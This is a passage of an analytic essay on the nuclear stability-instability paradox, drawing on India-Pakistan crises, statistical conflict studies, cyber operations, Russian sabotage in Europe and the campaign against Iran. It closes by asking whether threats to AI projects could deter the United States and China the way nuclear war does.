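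On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir, and Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed responsibility. On 26 February Indian aircraft bombed what India called a training camp near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory outside Kashmir. India had not bombed Pakistan proper since the 1971 war. India claimed to have killed many militants, while Pakistan said the bombs had hit nothing of value. The next day Pakistani aircraft bombed near Indian military positions in Kashmir and shot down an Indian fighter. During the fighting, Indian air defence crews mistook an Indian helicopter for an enemy aircraft and shot it down, killing six servicemen and a civilian. Pakistan captured the fighter's pilot but returned him two days later, and neither side struck again.

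On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, almost all of them tourists, near the Kashmiri town of Pahalgam. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India launched Operation Sindoor, a series of missile strikes on nine sites that it said militants were using. Some of the sites were in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. The Indian government called the strikes measured and said it had avoided military targets. Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian aircraft, and India later admitted losses without giving a number.

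On 8 May India said it had struck Pakistani air defences at several places, including Lahore. Both sides also used drones and artillery, and on 10 May they fired missiles at each other's air bases. India's targets included Nur Khan, an air base beside Rawalpindi and close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The same morning Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the authority that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then said no such meeting had taken place. A ceasefire followed that afternoon. By the two governments' counts, the four days of fighting killed roughly 70 people, not counting the militants India claimed to have killed. US President Donald Trump said his administration had stopped a nuclear conflict, while India insisted that the two militaries had settled the ceasefire directly.

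### Do low rungs stay low?

The table lists the crises in order. The last column shows whether each fits the confidence version of the paradox, in which both sides fight because they are confident the fighting will stay limited, or the fear version, in which the victim holds back because it fears escalation.

| Crisis | Trigger | Highest rung reached | Deaths | How it ended | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
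| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistani troops seize heights across the line | Limited war on India's side of the line | More than 1,000 soldiers | Pakistan withdraws under US pressure | Fear version for Pakistan's plan, confidence version for much of India's conduct |
| 2001–02 | Attacks on parliament and Kaluchak | About a million troops mobilised | Several at parliament, 32 at Kaluchak | Pakistani promises, US mediation | Fear version, in part |
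| Mumbai, 2008 | Gunmen attack the city | No Indian military strike | 166, excluding the attackers | Diplomacy and arrests | Fear version at most |
| Uri, 2016 | Attack on an army base | Ground raid across the line | 19 at Uri, 2 Pakistani soldiers by Pakistan's count | Pakistan denies the raid | Confidence version |
| Pulwama and Balakot, 2019 | Suicide bombing | Air strikes by both sides | 40 at Pulwama, 7 in the helicopter incident | Pakistan returns the pilot | Confidence version |
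| Pahalgam and Sindoor, 2025 | Massacre of tourists | Missile strikes on air bases by both sides | 26 at Pahalgam, about 70 in the fighting | Ceasefire after four days | Confidence version at first, brinkmanship at the end |

India made no military response in 2008, but it launched a ground raid in 2016, an air strike in 2019, and missile strikes on air bases in 2025. Its first move in 2025 would have seemed reckless in 2002. Pakistan's replies have also grown. It denied that the 2016 raid had happened, answered the 2019 air strike with one of its own, and fired missiles at Indian bases in 2025.

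One explanation is that governments become more willing to use force after crises that end without nuclear use. After Kargil, Malik told Kapur that if Pakistan could fight a limited war under the nuclear shadow, India could do something similar. Under the rule for a challenger, a state that uses force and sees no nuclear response will lower its estimate of *p*, the chance of reaching the top rung, and accept a more forceful option next time.

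However, the six crises that ended without nuclear use justify less confidence than they may inspire. If each had carried a 5% chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all six without any would be about 74%. At 10% per crisis it would be 53%, and at 20% it would be 26%. The record is therefore compatible with an unacceptably high risk per crisis. The military actions also differed, so a night raid in 2016 that did not lead to nuclear war is weak evidence about the danger of missiles landing near Pakistan's nuclear command. Kapur warned in 2008 that Pakistan might see an Indian advance as a threat to its existence, particularly if the advance endangered the command of its nuclear forces.

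Factors other than learning may also have contributed to the trend. All three forceful responses came under one prime minister, Narendra Modi, who had promised voters a harder line, and drones and accurate missiles let a government hit distant targets without sending troops. The trend might stop under a different leader. Even so, it gives little support to the view that rivals know where dangerous escalation begins and reliably stop short of it. India began Operation Sindoor by avoiding military targets but attacked Pakistan's air defences a day later.

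### Why Pakistan took the risk

Krepon thought the rivalry amply demonstrated one half of the paradox, that offsetting nuclear capabilities increase tension between rivals. He noted that Pakistan's active support for militants in Kashmir coincided with its acquisition of a covert nuclear capability, and that tensions grew again after the tests. He thought it was too early to say whether the other half, the avoidance of major war, would hold. He worried partly because new nuclear rivals know little about each other's forces and have to improvise in a crisis.

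In *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, Kapur accepts that nuclear weapons emboldened Pakistan but denies that the paradox explains how. He argues that the potential challenger in Cold War Europe had the stronger conventional forces, so it stood to gain if nuclear war became less likely. Pakistan is the weaker side. It can roughly match India near the border in the first weeks of a war, but after about six weeks India could field some 28 divisions against Pakistan's 21. India also has about twice as many combat aircraft. If both governments were sure that a conventional war would stay conventional, India could answer a raid with an invasion and win. A very stable nuclear balance should therefore make Pakistan cautious.

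Suppose stopping Pakistani support for the insurgency is worth 30 units to India, and India would lose 20 units in a conventional war and 10,000 in a nuclear war. If an invasion has only a 0.01% chance of leading to nuclear war, India's expected loss is 21 units, so it invades. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 120 units, so India holds back. Pakistan can support the insurgency safely only in the second case. Kapur's argument also depends on small attacks being fairly safe, because otherwise Pakistan would not dare to make them. *Nuclear Deterrence Failure in South Asia* (Waris 2017), a student paper based largely on Kapur's work, reports that he calls the result the "instability-instability paradox".

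What Pakistani officials told Kapur directly supports this account. Benazir Bhutto, who first became prime minister in 1988, said army officers were convinced that India could not resort to conventional war because Pakistan had a nuclear deterrent. She said the army showed her a plan resembling the Kargil operation in 1989 and again in 1996, and that she rejected it because Pakistan lacked the diplomatic strength to benefit from it. Jalil Jilani, a senior foreign ministry official, said that conventional fighting could always "get out of hand", and that this risk both deterred India and gave other countries a stake in settling the dispute. Bhutto's account calls for some caution because she was recalling events many years old and disliked the army. Jilani's is stronger evidence because he was describing a policy he did not disown.

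If Kapur is right, NATO's remedy of coupling would do harm in South Asia, because a greater danger of nuclear war would protect raids by Pakistan, the weaker state, while a smaller danger should discourage them. Kapur noted that India grew more confident after Kargil that it could fight a limited war, and that Pakistan later behaved more moderately. He admitted that he could not separate the effect of India's threats from that of other influences, such as American pressure after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

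Later events have weakened the hopeful part of this argument. India has been much readier to retaliate since 2016, as Kapur's logic would predict of a government less afraid of nuclear war, but militants still attacked at Pulwama and Pahalgam. Nobody can count the attacks that Indian threats prevented, so these two do not prove that the threats failed. But the record suggests that a more confident India retaliates more forcefully without necessarily reducing violence in Kashmir.

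Another difficulty is that militants may choose their own targets. Kapur argues that Pakistan's government nurtured the groups behind attacks like the one on India's parliament, that its nuclear weapons made that support safer, and that the groups do not always obey it. He does not claim that the government ordered the parliament attack. Nuclear weapons might therefore explain why Pakistan supported militants, but not when a particular massacre happened or how large it was. The idea of a cautious challenger weighing gains against the chance of nuclear war fits Kargil much better than Pahalgam, where India and Pakistan disagree about who was responsible.

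### Did nuclear weapons limit the fighting?

Ganguly (2008), in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, examines the same first decade and is more optimistic. He argues that nuclear weapons kept the crises of 1999 and 2001–02 from becoming full-scale wars, and that the conflict has causes other than nuclear weapons, chiefly the dispute over Kashmir. He and Hagerty had argued earlier that both governments had compelling reasons to attack but held back because they feared a war might turn nuclear.

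Ganguly has acknowledged that Pakistan's emerging nuclear capability helped to embolden its army to aid the insurgency, and he and Hagerty thought that Pakistan probably would not have attempted Kargil without nuclear weapons. Kapur accepts that those weapons ruled out a deliberate Indian invasion. Ganguly and Kapur therefore both think that nuclear weapons helped to start the Kargil war and limited how far it could escalate. They disagree about how much nuclear weapons helped to end the crises, and about whether a region with more frequent crises but no full-scale war is more stable than before.

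The crisis of 2001–02 shows how hard that is to settle. Kapur finds that nuclear weapons did little to restrain India in January 2002, when it feared heavy casualties and believed its diplomacy was working. He thinks they contributed to its restraint in June, but less than American assurances and India's wish not to offend Washington. Yet he also argues that nuclear weapons encouraged Pakistan partly because they attract foreign attention. By the same reasoning, if American envoys hurried to South Asia because both sides had nuclear weapons, some of the restraint he attributes to diplomacy was also an effect of those weapons.

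Foreign mediation has helped contain crises between India and Pakistan. *Investigating Crises*, a study of South Asian crises by the Stimson Center, an American research institute, calls American crisis management instrumental in keeping Kargil limited and critical in reinforcing Vajpayee's decision not to go to war in 2002. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, observes that de-escalation has usually needed successful outside intervention. But a government that expects such intervention may take more risks. At Kargil, Pakistan hoped that foreign governments would intervene on favourable terms, but they told it to leave. A senior American defence official complained to Kapur that the Indians behind Cold Start thought they could fight for three or four days before the international community stopped them. If both sides rely on the same mediator, a crisis is most dangerous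 when that mediator is slow, distracted or distrusted.

### Disputes before and after nuclear weapons

In his 2007 book, *Dangerous Deterrent*, Kapur also tried to measure the change by counting the months between 1972 and 2002 in which India and Pakistan had any military confrontation, however small. He began after the 1971 war because Pakistan's defeat had transformed its calculations. The percentages below are calculated from his figures, as reproduced by Waris.

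| Period | Months | Months with a dispute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before nuclear capability, 1972–89 | 216 | 30 | 14% |
| Undeclared capability, 1990–May 1998 | 101 | 73 | 72% |
| After the tests, to 2002 | 55 | 45 | 82% |

Disputes were about 5.2 times as frequent in the second period as in the first, and 5.9 times as frequent in the third as in the first. Waris describes the overall change as an increase of almost 585%, but a rate 5.9 times as high is an increase of about 490%. The argument holds with either figure, because the rivalry still became far more violent as it became nuclear.

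The Kashmir insurgency could also explain the increase in disputes. It began in 1989, almost exactly where Kapur divides his first two periods, and an insurgency with foreign support would have produced clashes along the Line of Control even if neither country had nuclear weapons. Most of the increase comes between those two periods. The 1998 tests made much less difference. If disputes had continued at the rate of the 1990s, the 55 months after the tests would have contained about 40 months of dispute instead of 45. The months are also not independent of one another, because a single long insurgency can fill dozens of them, so the 372 months in the sample are closer to one event with two possible causes than to 372 separate observations.

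Kapur does not deny that the insurgency had local roots, but he argues that Pakistan could exploit it on such a scale because nuclear weapons protected it from an all-out Indian reply. He also attributes the timing to the war against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, which had shown Pakistan how to use guerrillas, and to the end of the Cold War, which raised hopes that other countries would take up the Kashmir question. His interviews are better evidence for the nuclear explanation than his monthly totals. An episode he mentions counts against that explanation. India was already accusing Pakistan of supporting Sikh separatists in Indian Punjab in the mid-1980s, some years before Pakistan could, by his estimate, have assembled a weapon. Pakistan evidently did not need a bomb to help rebels in India, though a bomb may have let it help them more boldly.

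The measure also counts a month with one skirmish the same as a month of the Kargil war, so it shows how often the two countries clashed but not how severely. Starting in 1972 leaves out the wars of 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, which were fought without nuclear weapons and were all at least as large as any conflict since. Including them could support the claim that nuclear weapons made wars smaller. Nuclear weapons may have led to both fewer large wars and more small clashes, which would fit the paradox's basic prediction quite well.

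### What each government believed

Scholars who use the paradox to explain Kargil often disagree about what the paradox means. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* reviews literature in which Ganguly attributes the effect to fear of nuclear escalation, while Kenneth Waltz attributes it to the impossibility of fighting at high levels. These are the fear and confidence versions of the paradox, respectively, and they cannot both describe a single belief that India and Pakistan shared.

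The two governments may have held different beliefs about the risk of escalation, however. In Jilani's account, Pakistan's strategy relied on India's worry that fighting would get out of hand, which fits the fear version. But Vajpayee said that his government never thought Pakistan would use nuclear weapons, even if Indian troops crossed the line, and India fought hard for every peak. Military strength then decided the battle, with help from American pressure, as the confidence version would predict. If these recollections are accurate, Pakistan overestimated India's fear when it started the war. It was right only in expecting India to rule out a full-scale invasion.

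Krepon had that sort of error in mind when he put misperception at the centre of the South Asian problem. Uncertainty about an enemy can make a government careful, but it also makes miscalculation more likely. In the standoff of 2001–02, India's planners limited their planned attack because of Pakistan's weapons, so the fear version partly fits that crisis. But they still believed they could send three corps into Pakistan without crossing its nuclear threshold, and nobody tested whether Pakistan's generals placed that threshold where they did.

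Mumbai outwardly comes closest to the fear version, since India did not respond militarily to a terrible attack. *India and Pakistan*, an article in the Australian journal The Strategist, argues that Pakistan had made the paradox "go one way", leaving India either to endure militant attacks or to retaliate in a way that crossed Pakistan's nuclear red lines. With its 2016 raid and 2019 air strike, India tried to find an option between these two. Both times it evidently trusted that a limited strike would stay limited, and Pakistan showed the same trust in 2019 by striking back within a day.

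Operation Sindoor began in that spirit too. By its fourth day, with missiles hitting air bases and Pakistan publicly mentioning its nuclear command, the contest looked more like the brinkmanship that Schelling described. Both governments claimed success afterwards. An October 2025 commentary in South Asian Voices, an online magazine on regional security, argued that Pakistan's performance had upset assumptions about how lopsided deterrence between the two countries was. Many Indians took the strikes on the air bases as proof that their country could hit Pakistan hard despite the nuclear risk. If each government enters the next crisis believing that the other backed down in this one, both will expect to win by pushing harder.

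## Evidence from other nuclear rivals, cyber operations and sabotage campaigns

India and Pakistan are a common example of the paradox, partly because their history seems to fit it so well. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) object in *No paradox here?* that the same is true of the Cold War, the other common example, and that cases chosen for their outcome cannot show what nuclear weapons do in general. Statistical studies try to avoid this problem by comparing many states, most of which have never had nuclear weapons.

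### Wars and disputes between nuclear powers

The best-known of these studies, *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009), supports the paradox. It found that disputes and wars were more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both had them, war was much less likely, but the two states took more risks in disputes short of war.

Each observation in the study is one pair of states in one year. The war analysis covers about 455,600 of these pair-years, 62 of which had a war. Both states had nuclear weapons in 805 pair-years, and none of those had a war.

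*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller 2015) reworked the analysis and found neither effect. Pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely than other pairs to fight wars, nor were they significantly more or less prone to low-level conflict. The earlier results had implied that nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars, a figure that Bell and Miller (2013) attributed to a computational error.

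Rauchhaus's method has trouble with the absence of any war among the nuclear pairs. He used a form of logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an event. Because no nuclear pair fought a war, the best-fitting multiplier is zero. The software works with the multiplier's logarithm, which falls towards minus infinity until the calculation stops. The resulting estimate is an enormous effect that means very little.

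Bell and Miller used a method that penalises extreme estimates, which in the simplest case works like adding half an observation to each cell of the table. Zero wars in 805 pair-years becomes half a war in 806, a rate of 0.06%, compared with 0.014% for all other pairs. Nuclear pairs, which had looked millions of times safer in the same data, now look more than four times as dangerous, before adjusting for other differences between the pairs.

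A rough calculation shows why neither figure is very reliable. If nuclear pairs fought wars at the same rate as other pairs, 805 pair-years would produce about 0.11 wars, with a 90% chance of none. But most pairs of states are too far apart or too indifferent to each other to fight. Suppose that 200 of the 805 pair-years belonged to serious rivals that, without nuclear weapons, would have gone to war in 2% of years. They should then have fought about four wars, and the chance of none would be about 2%. The absence of war is therefore either unremarkable or striking, depending on which states the nuclear powers are compared with. The finding is also fragile because, as Kargil shows, a war could easily appear, and just one in 805 pair-years would have given nuclear pairs a rate nine times that of the rest.

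The two studies differ on smaller disputes mainly because of how they treat conflicts from before the states had nuclear weapons. Governments often build a bomb because they have a dangerous enemy. India and Pakistan, for example, had already fought three wars. If a comparison leaves out this history, it can wrongly attribute earlier hostility to nuclear weapons. When Bell and Miller accounted for each pair's earlier conflicts, the evidence for the paradox largely disappeared. Nuclear weapons may still affect small disputes, because a study of so few nuclear pairs could easily miss a moderate effect.

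Bailo and Goldsmith score conflict between pairs of states from 0 to 6, according to how hostile the two states were and how many people died. From 1954 to 2010, pairs without nuclear weapons averaged 0.01 and pairs with one nuclear state averaged 0.04. Pairs with two nuclear states, of which there were only 44, averaged 0.25. The last column and bottom row of the table are calculated from these averages.

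| Pair | Years with both nuclear | Average conflict score | Share of all conflict between nuclear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 21 | 3.54 | 27% |
| United States–Soviet Union/Russia | 57 | 1.00 | 20% |
| United States–China | 47 | 1.09 | 18% |
| Soviet Union/Russia–China | 47 | 0.80 | 13% |
| United States–Pakistan | 21 | 0.93 | 7% |
| The other 39 pairs | 922 | about 0.04 | 14% |

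Five pairs account for about 86% of the conflict between nuclear states, and India and Pakistan alone account for more than a quarter. The other 39 pairs score about the same on average as pairs with only one nuclear state, and 25 of them had no conflict. So the high average for nuclear pairs comes from those five, several of which were hostile for reasons other than nuclear weapons.

Having nuclear weapons is also a poor measure of mutual vulnerability. The table includes the United States and Pakistan, although Pakistan had no missile that could reach American cities. *Nuclear weapons, existential threats, and the stability-instability paradox* (Early and Asal, 2018) criticizes recent research for largely ignoring such differences in how badly nuclear states can hurt each other. Because the paradox depends on mutual vulnerability, a study that treats all nuclear pairs alike does not quite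 test it.

Bailo and Goldsmith used synthetic control to get a fairer comparison. For each nuclear pair, they combined other pairs of states into an artificial one, weighted so that its record of conflict resembled the real pair's before both states had nuclear weapons. They then checked whether the real pair became more violent than the artificial one. They could do this for only three rivalries, because the method requires a long record from before both sides had nuclear weapons.

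The artificial India–Pakistan pair is 57% Egypt–Israel and 32% Greece–Turkey, with two Latin American pairs making up the rest. Bailo and Goldsmith date Pakistan's nuclear capability to 1990. After that, conflict between India and Pakistan rose sharply while conflict in the artificial pair changed little, which fits the paradox. However, the Kashmir insurgency had begun a year earlier, so the method has the same timing problem as Kapur's count of monthly disputes. Egypt and Israel had also signed a peace treaty in 1979, which makes them a questionable guide to how a non-nuclear India and Pakistan would have behaved in the 1990s.

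Neither of the other rivalries fits the paradox. Conflict between China and India did not rise after India acquired nuclear capability in 1988. Bailo and Goldsmith suggest that neither government cared enough about the disputed border to take serious risks over it, in which case *g*, the gain from attacking, was too low for the paradox to operate. Conflict between North Korea and the United States was lower after 2006 than in the artificial pair, although Powell's model predicts more conflict from a weak but determined state. That comparison covers only four years after North Korea's first test, so it is weak evidence either way.

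The data stop before the deadliest recent clash between China and India. In June 2020, soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan Valley, and at least 24 died. The two governments had agreed years earlier not to use firearms near the disputed line. Both countries had nuclear weapons, but the agreement probably affected how the soldiers fought more than those weapons did.

Related studies have produced mixed results. Bell and Miller did find that nuclear states start more small conflicts with non-nuclear ones, apparently because their interests expand after they get the bomb and bring them into dispute with new opponents. *Does the bomb really embolden?* reanalyses their data with different assumptions about how pairs of states vary, and finds that this effect is not robust, though a deterrent effect is. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, looked at all international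 crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained about using violence, but that nuclear weapons made little difference to how often crises happened.

The recent result most favourable to the paradox comes from Atwell and Logan's *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026). They argue that earlier studies gave mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict, such as one state arming another's enemies. Using a new measure of indirect conflict, they find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight this way. Such conflict matches the paradox's account of the Cold War better than border clashes do. But the result may also arise because the main nuclear powers have interests all over the world and would compete through local allies even without nuclear weapons.

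*The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast episode on the study, extends the argument to covert action and cyber operations. This is plausible, but arming a rival's enemy in a third country is quite different from damaging a power station inside the rival's borders.

### Restraint and escalation in cyberspace

Cyber operations are the closest existing match for covert attacks on AI projects. An intruder can damage equipment or corrupt data from another continent, and the victim may take months to notice or may never be sure who did it. States often attack each other this way, yet no cyberattack is known to have started a war.

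States avoid the most destructive cyberattacks but carry out many minor ones. Lindsay and Gartzke, in *Coercion through Cyberspace*, explain this pattern with a version of the stability–instability paradox. If a government caused a disaster with cyberattacks, the victim would have strong reason to find out who was responsible and could retaliate in many ways, including with missiles. The attacker would also endanger the networks it uses for trade and spying. A small intrusion carries little of this risk, because it is cheap, the attacker can deny it, and few victims would start a war over it.

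On this account, cyber conflict stays small mostly because bombs and missiles that both sides can see deter catastrophic attacks. Cyberspace offers no second strike in Wohlstetter's sense, since a state that reveals which flaw it plans to exploit gives its rival a chance to fix it. Cyber weapons are therefore poorly suited to open threats and better suited to secret damage. If so, cyber conflict could also stay small between states without nuclear weapons, provided each feared the other's conventional forces enough.

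The effect of a cyber operation also depends on when a state uses it. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue for asking how cyber capabilities lead to escalation under particular political conditions. One of their mechanisms is pressure release, in which a government uses a cyber operation to respond without killing anyone. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike, and the United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead. Another mechanism is a spark, in which the operation itself starts a crisis. The worrying case is what they call escalation inversion. When two states already expect war, cyber capabilities that used to relieve pressure become a reason to strike early, because they work best against an unprepared opponent.

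Experiments give some support to the idea that people treat cyberattacks differently. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked members of the American public how the United States should respond to various attacks, varying the means of attack separately from the damage. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with similar effects. The title compares the gap people seem to perceive between cyberattacks and other attacks to a firebreak, a strip of cleared land that stops a forest fire from spreading.

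In the rule for a challenger, the respondents' restraint lowers *r*, the chance that the victim responds, which makes sabotage more attractive whatever happens at the top rung. But the experiment compared means of attack, so it cannot show that fear of nuclear war caused the restraint. Respondents may have found a cyberattack less outrageous than an air strike. They also answered from home, without seeing deaths on television or hearing generals urge them to act.

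Wargames come somewhat closer to the pressure of a real decision. Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a series of them for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), in which 580 players worked in teams as the leaders of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. The organisers gave some teams a cyber exploit that could interfere with the enemy's nuclear command system and told some that their own system was vulnerable to such an exploit. They compared teams with both, one or neither of these conditions to see whether people under cyber threat would rush to use nuclear weapons before losing control of them.

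The players' fear about their own vulnerability gave them no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons preemptively. Teams that were confident in their cyber exploit caused more concern, because they tended to plan more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. To a lesser extent, vulnerable teams were inclined to give local commanders authority to launch, or to automate the launch, so that a cyberattack could not stop them from retaliating.

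These results are reassuring about minor sabotage but worrying about sabotage near the top of the escalation ladder. Breaking into a rival's factory doesn't affect its second-strike capability, but breaking into its nuclear command system weakens the mutual vulnerability that was supposed to keep the conflict small. It may also push the rival into arrangements that make an accidental launch more likely. However, players in a game risk nothing, and real leaders might be more cautious with an exploit that nobody can test in advance.

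The damage from a cyberattack can also spread far beyond its target. In 2017, malware known as NotPetya, which the United States and Britain attributed to Russia's military, spread from Ukrainian businesses to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Western governments publicly blamed Russia, imposed sanctions and brought criminal charges, but did not use force. The episode supports the view that a cyberattack can do serious damage without leading to war. However, Russia apparently had not planned most of the damage, so whether the conflict escalated depended on how the victims chose to react.

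### Russian sabotage in Europe since 2022

Russia's campaign in Europe fits the paradox more closely than most cyber incidents do, because it involves physical damage inside members of a nuclear alliance. Since the full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments have blamed Russia for arson, explosions, attacks on railways and assassination plots. Russia denies responsibility. In *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (2025), Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, counted 3 Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The Associated Press had documented 59 incidents by March 2025, but its count also included cyberattacks, propaganda and spying.

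Part of the increase in recorded attacks may come from better detection, because police look harder for a Russian connection in warehouse fires after the first few cases. Other attacks may have been mistaken for accidents. Still, a rise from 3 to 34 in two years is too large to dismiss, and the attacks continued. In November 2025 an explosion damaged a Polish railway line used to supply Ukraine. Prime Minister Donald Tusk called it an unprecedented act of sabotage.

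Many of the people who carried out the attacks were amateurs whom Russian handlers had hired online. In March 2024 a group of young men set fire to a London warehouse that held goods bound for Ukraine, and a British court later convicted them. Hired criminals are easy to replace and give Moscow some deniability, though perhaps less than it seems. *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* tested American reactions to hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors in three surveys, and found that using proxies softened those reactions only modestly. European governments have often named Russia as the sponsor, and have held back from force for reasons other than doubt about who was responsible.

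The campaign has stayed limited so far. NATO governments have expelled diplomats, closed consulates, arrested suspects and sent ships to guard undersea cables, but none has announced an armed attack on Russia in response. The most dangerous known incident came in July 2024, when parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at cargo depots in Germany and Britain. Western officials feared the fires were a trial run for attacks on flights to North America. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that President Biden's advisers had warned senior Russian officials that the United States would hold Russia responsible if the plot led to a disaster. If that report is accurate, US officials did not trust the nuclear balance to keep the sabotage limited and thought they had to state a limit themselves.

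Mutual vulnerability cannot explain the timing of Russia's sabotage campaign, because NATO and Russia could destroy each other long before 2022. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine that year, Russia could expect to gain more from sabotage because it could disrupt aid to Ukraine. Russian agents had also used sabotage earlier. Czech authorities blame Russian military intelligence for the 2014 explosions at an ammunition depot in Vrbětice, which killed two people.

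Mutual vulnerability may explain the West's restrained response better. NATO is stronger than Russia in conventional forces, and its members could threaten a much harsher reply if they were sure that a fight would stay conventional. In that respect, Russia's position resembles Pakistan's in Kapur's account. But even states without nuclear weapons would have little reason to go to war over a burned warehouse. Western restraint is therefore consistent with the fear version of the paradox but can be explained without it.

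### The campaign against Iran's nuclear programme

Iran is a useful comparison because it has no nuclear weapons, so its opponents could attack it without risking nuclear retaliation. The United States has nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. Hendrycks and Khoja also prefer this comparison for MAIM.

The best-known operation was Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010 and journalists have traced to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. For a time, Iranian engineers seem to have blamed faulty parts. Iran replaced the machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing, so the physical delay was modest. David Sanger, the journalist who gave the fullest account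 of the operation, reported that one American aim was to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran, so in Healey and Jervis's terms the sabotage was meant to release pressure.

The attacks continued for more than a decade. Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz, and in November gunmen killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western officials regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work. Another attack cut the power at Natanz in April 2021. Within days, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, closer than ever to the 90% normally used in weapons.

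Iran also retaliated, usually against easier targets than the states that had attacked it at home. American officials blamed it for cyberattacks on American banks from late 2011 and for malware that wiped some 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company in 2012. Repeated sabotage and retaliation therefore developed between states that were not mutually vulnerable to nuclear attack. The clearest lesson for the paradox is that a long sabotage campaign does not prove that a stable nuclear balance produced it.

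The covert campaign became open war in June 2025. On 13 June, a day after the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations, Israel began air strikes on nuclear sites, missile forces and senior commanders. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and then, after giving advance notice, attacked an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed within two days, but Israel and the United States began another war against Iran in late February 2026.

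Comparing the campaign against Iran with the Russian campaign seems to support the idea that the risk of nuclear war keeps sabotage limited, but two cases that differ in so many ways cannot establish the cause. Russia's sabotage in NATO countries has stopped short of open attack, while the campaign against Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, ended in two wars. However, Israel's government described an Iranian bomb as a threat to the country's existence, and no NATO government has described sabotage such as warehouse fires that way. The Russian campaign is also much newer. In 2014, four years after the discovery of Stuxnet, an observer could have concluded that sabotage in Iran would stay limited too.

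Conventional deterrence may explain much of the long delay before the open strikes. For years, Israel had to expect that an attack on Iran would bring thousands of rockets from Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. Israel badly weakened Hezbollah in the autumn of 2024 and damaged Iran's air defences that October. This reduced the harm Iran's response could do, which is *c* in the rule for a challenger, and eight months later Israel attacked openly. Sabotage had been the cautious option, and it became less necessary as Iran grew less able to hurt its attackers.

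The timing of attacks may also depend on how close the target is to success. The Rising Powers Initiative, an academic research project, describes statistical work which finds that the risk of attack grows as a state approaches a nuclear weapon and falls sharply once it has one, though not below the risk for states that never tried. Beardsley and Asal similarly found that states with nuclear weapons programmes were more prone to crises. Rivals have the strongest reason to attack just before the project succeeds, and the state under attack has a strong reason to get past that point quickly. Iran's decision to enrich uranium further after the 2021 attack at Natanz fits this pattern, although Iran may also have wanted a stronger bargaining position in its talks with the United States at the time.

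## Whether AI powers have a top rung that holds

By June 2025 Iran had little left to deter its attackers, and they moved from covert sabotage to air strikes. The stability–instability paradox applies instead when both rivals fear the top rung of escalation and neither can escape it. For the United States and China, that rung could be nuclear war or the destruction of both countries' AI projects. Advocates of MAIM hope the threat to AI projects will restrain the two countries in a similar way to the threat of nuclear war.

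### Nuclear war over Taiwan

In *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, Hiim and Tunsjø (2025) argue that a limited conventional war is more likely in maritime East Asia today than a land war was in Cold War Europe, and that such a war could lead to a limited nuclear war. They attribute this to geography. Central Europe was small, with cities and military targets close together, so Soviet and Western leaders both expected that a war there would be very hard to control. A war over Taiwan would take place mainly on the island and in the surrounding sea and air, so each government might believe it could confine the fighting there.

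The United States also has less at stake in Taiwan than it had in Europe during the Cold War. Hiim and Tunsjø write in *The Geography of a U.S.-China War*, a shorter version of the argument, that Soviet control of Europe would have been a disaster for the United States, so its nuclear threats were believable. Losing Taiwan would be bad but would not threaten the United States' existence. The United States keeps no tripwire force (a garrison whose loss would draw it into the war) on the island and has given Taiwan no firm guarantee. Chinese leaders could persuade themselves that the Americans would stay out or fight cautiously.

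The geography lowers *p*, the chance in the challenger's rule that an attack leads to the top rung. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of nuclear war made the expected loss 120 against a gain of 50, so the challenger did not invade. If fighting at sea kept that chance to 0.2%, the expected loss would be 40 and the challenger would invade. This is the confidence version of the paradox, and Hiim and Tunsjø's remedy resembles flexible response. They want the United States to keep the local conventional balance from tilting too far towards China, because they doubt it would risk losing New York to defend Taipei.

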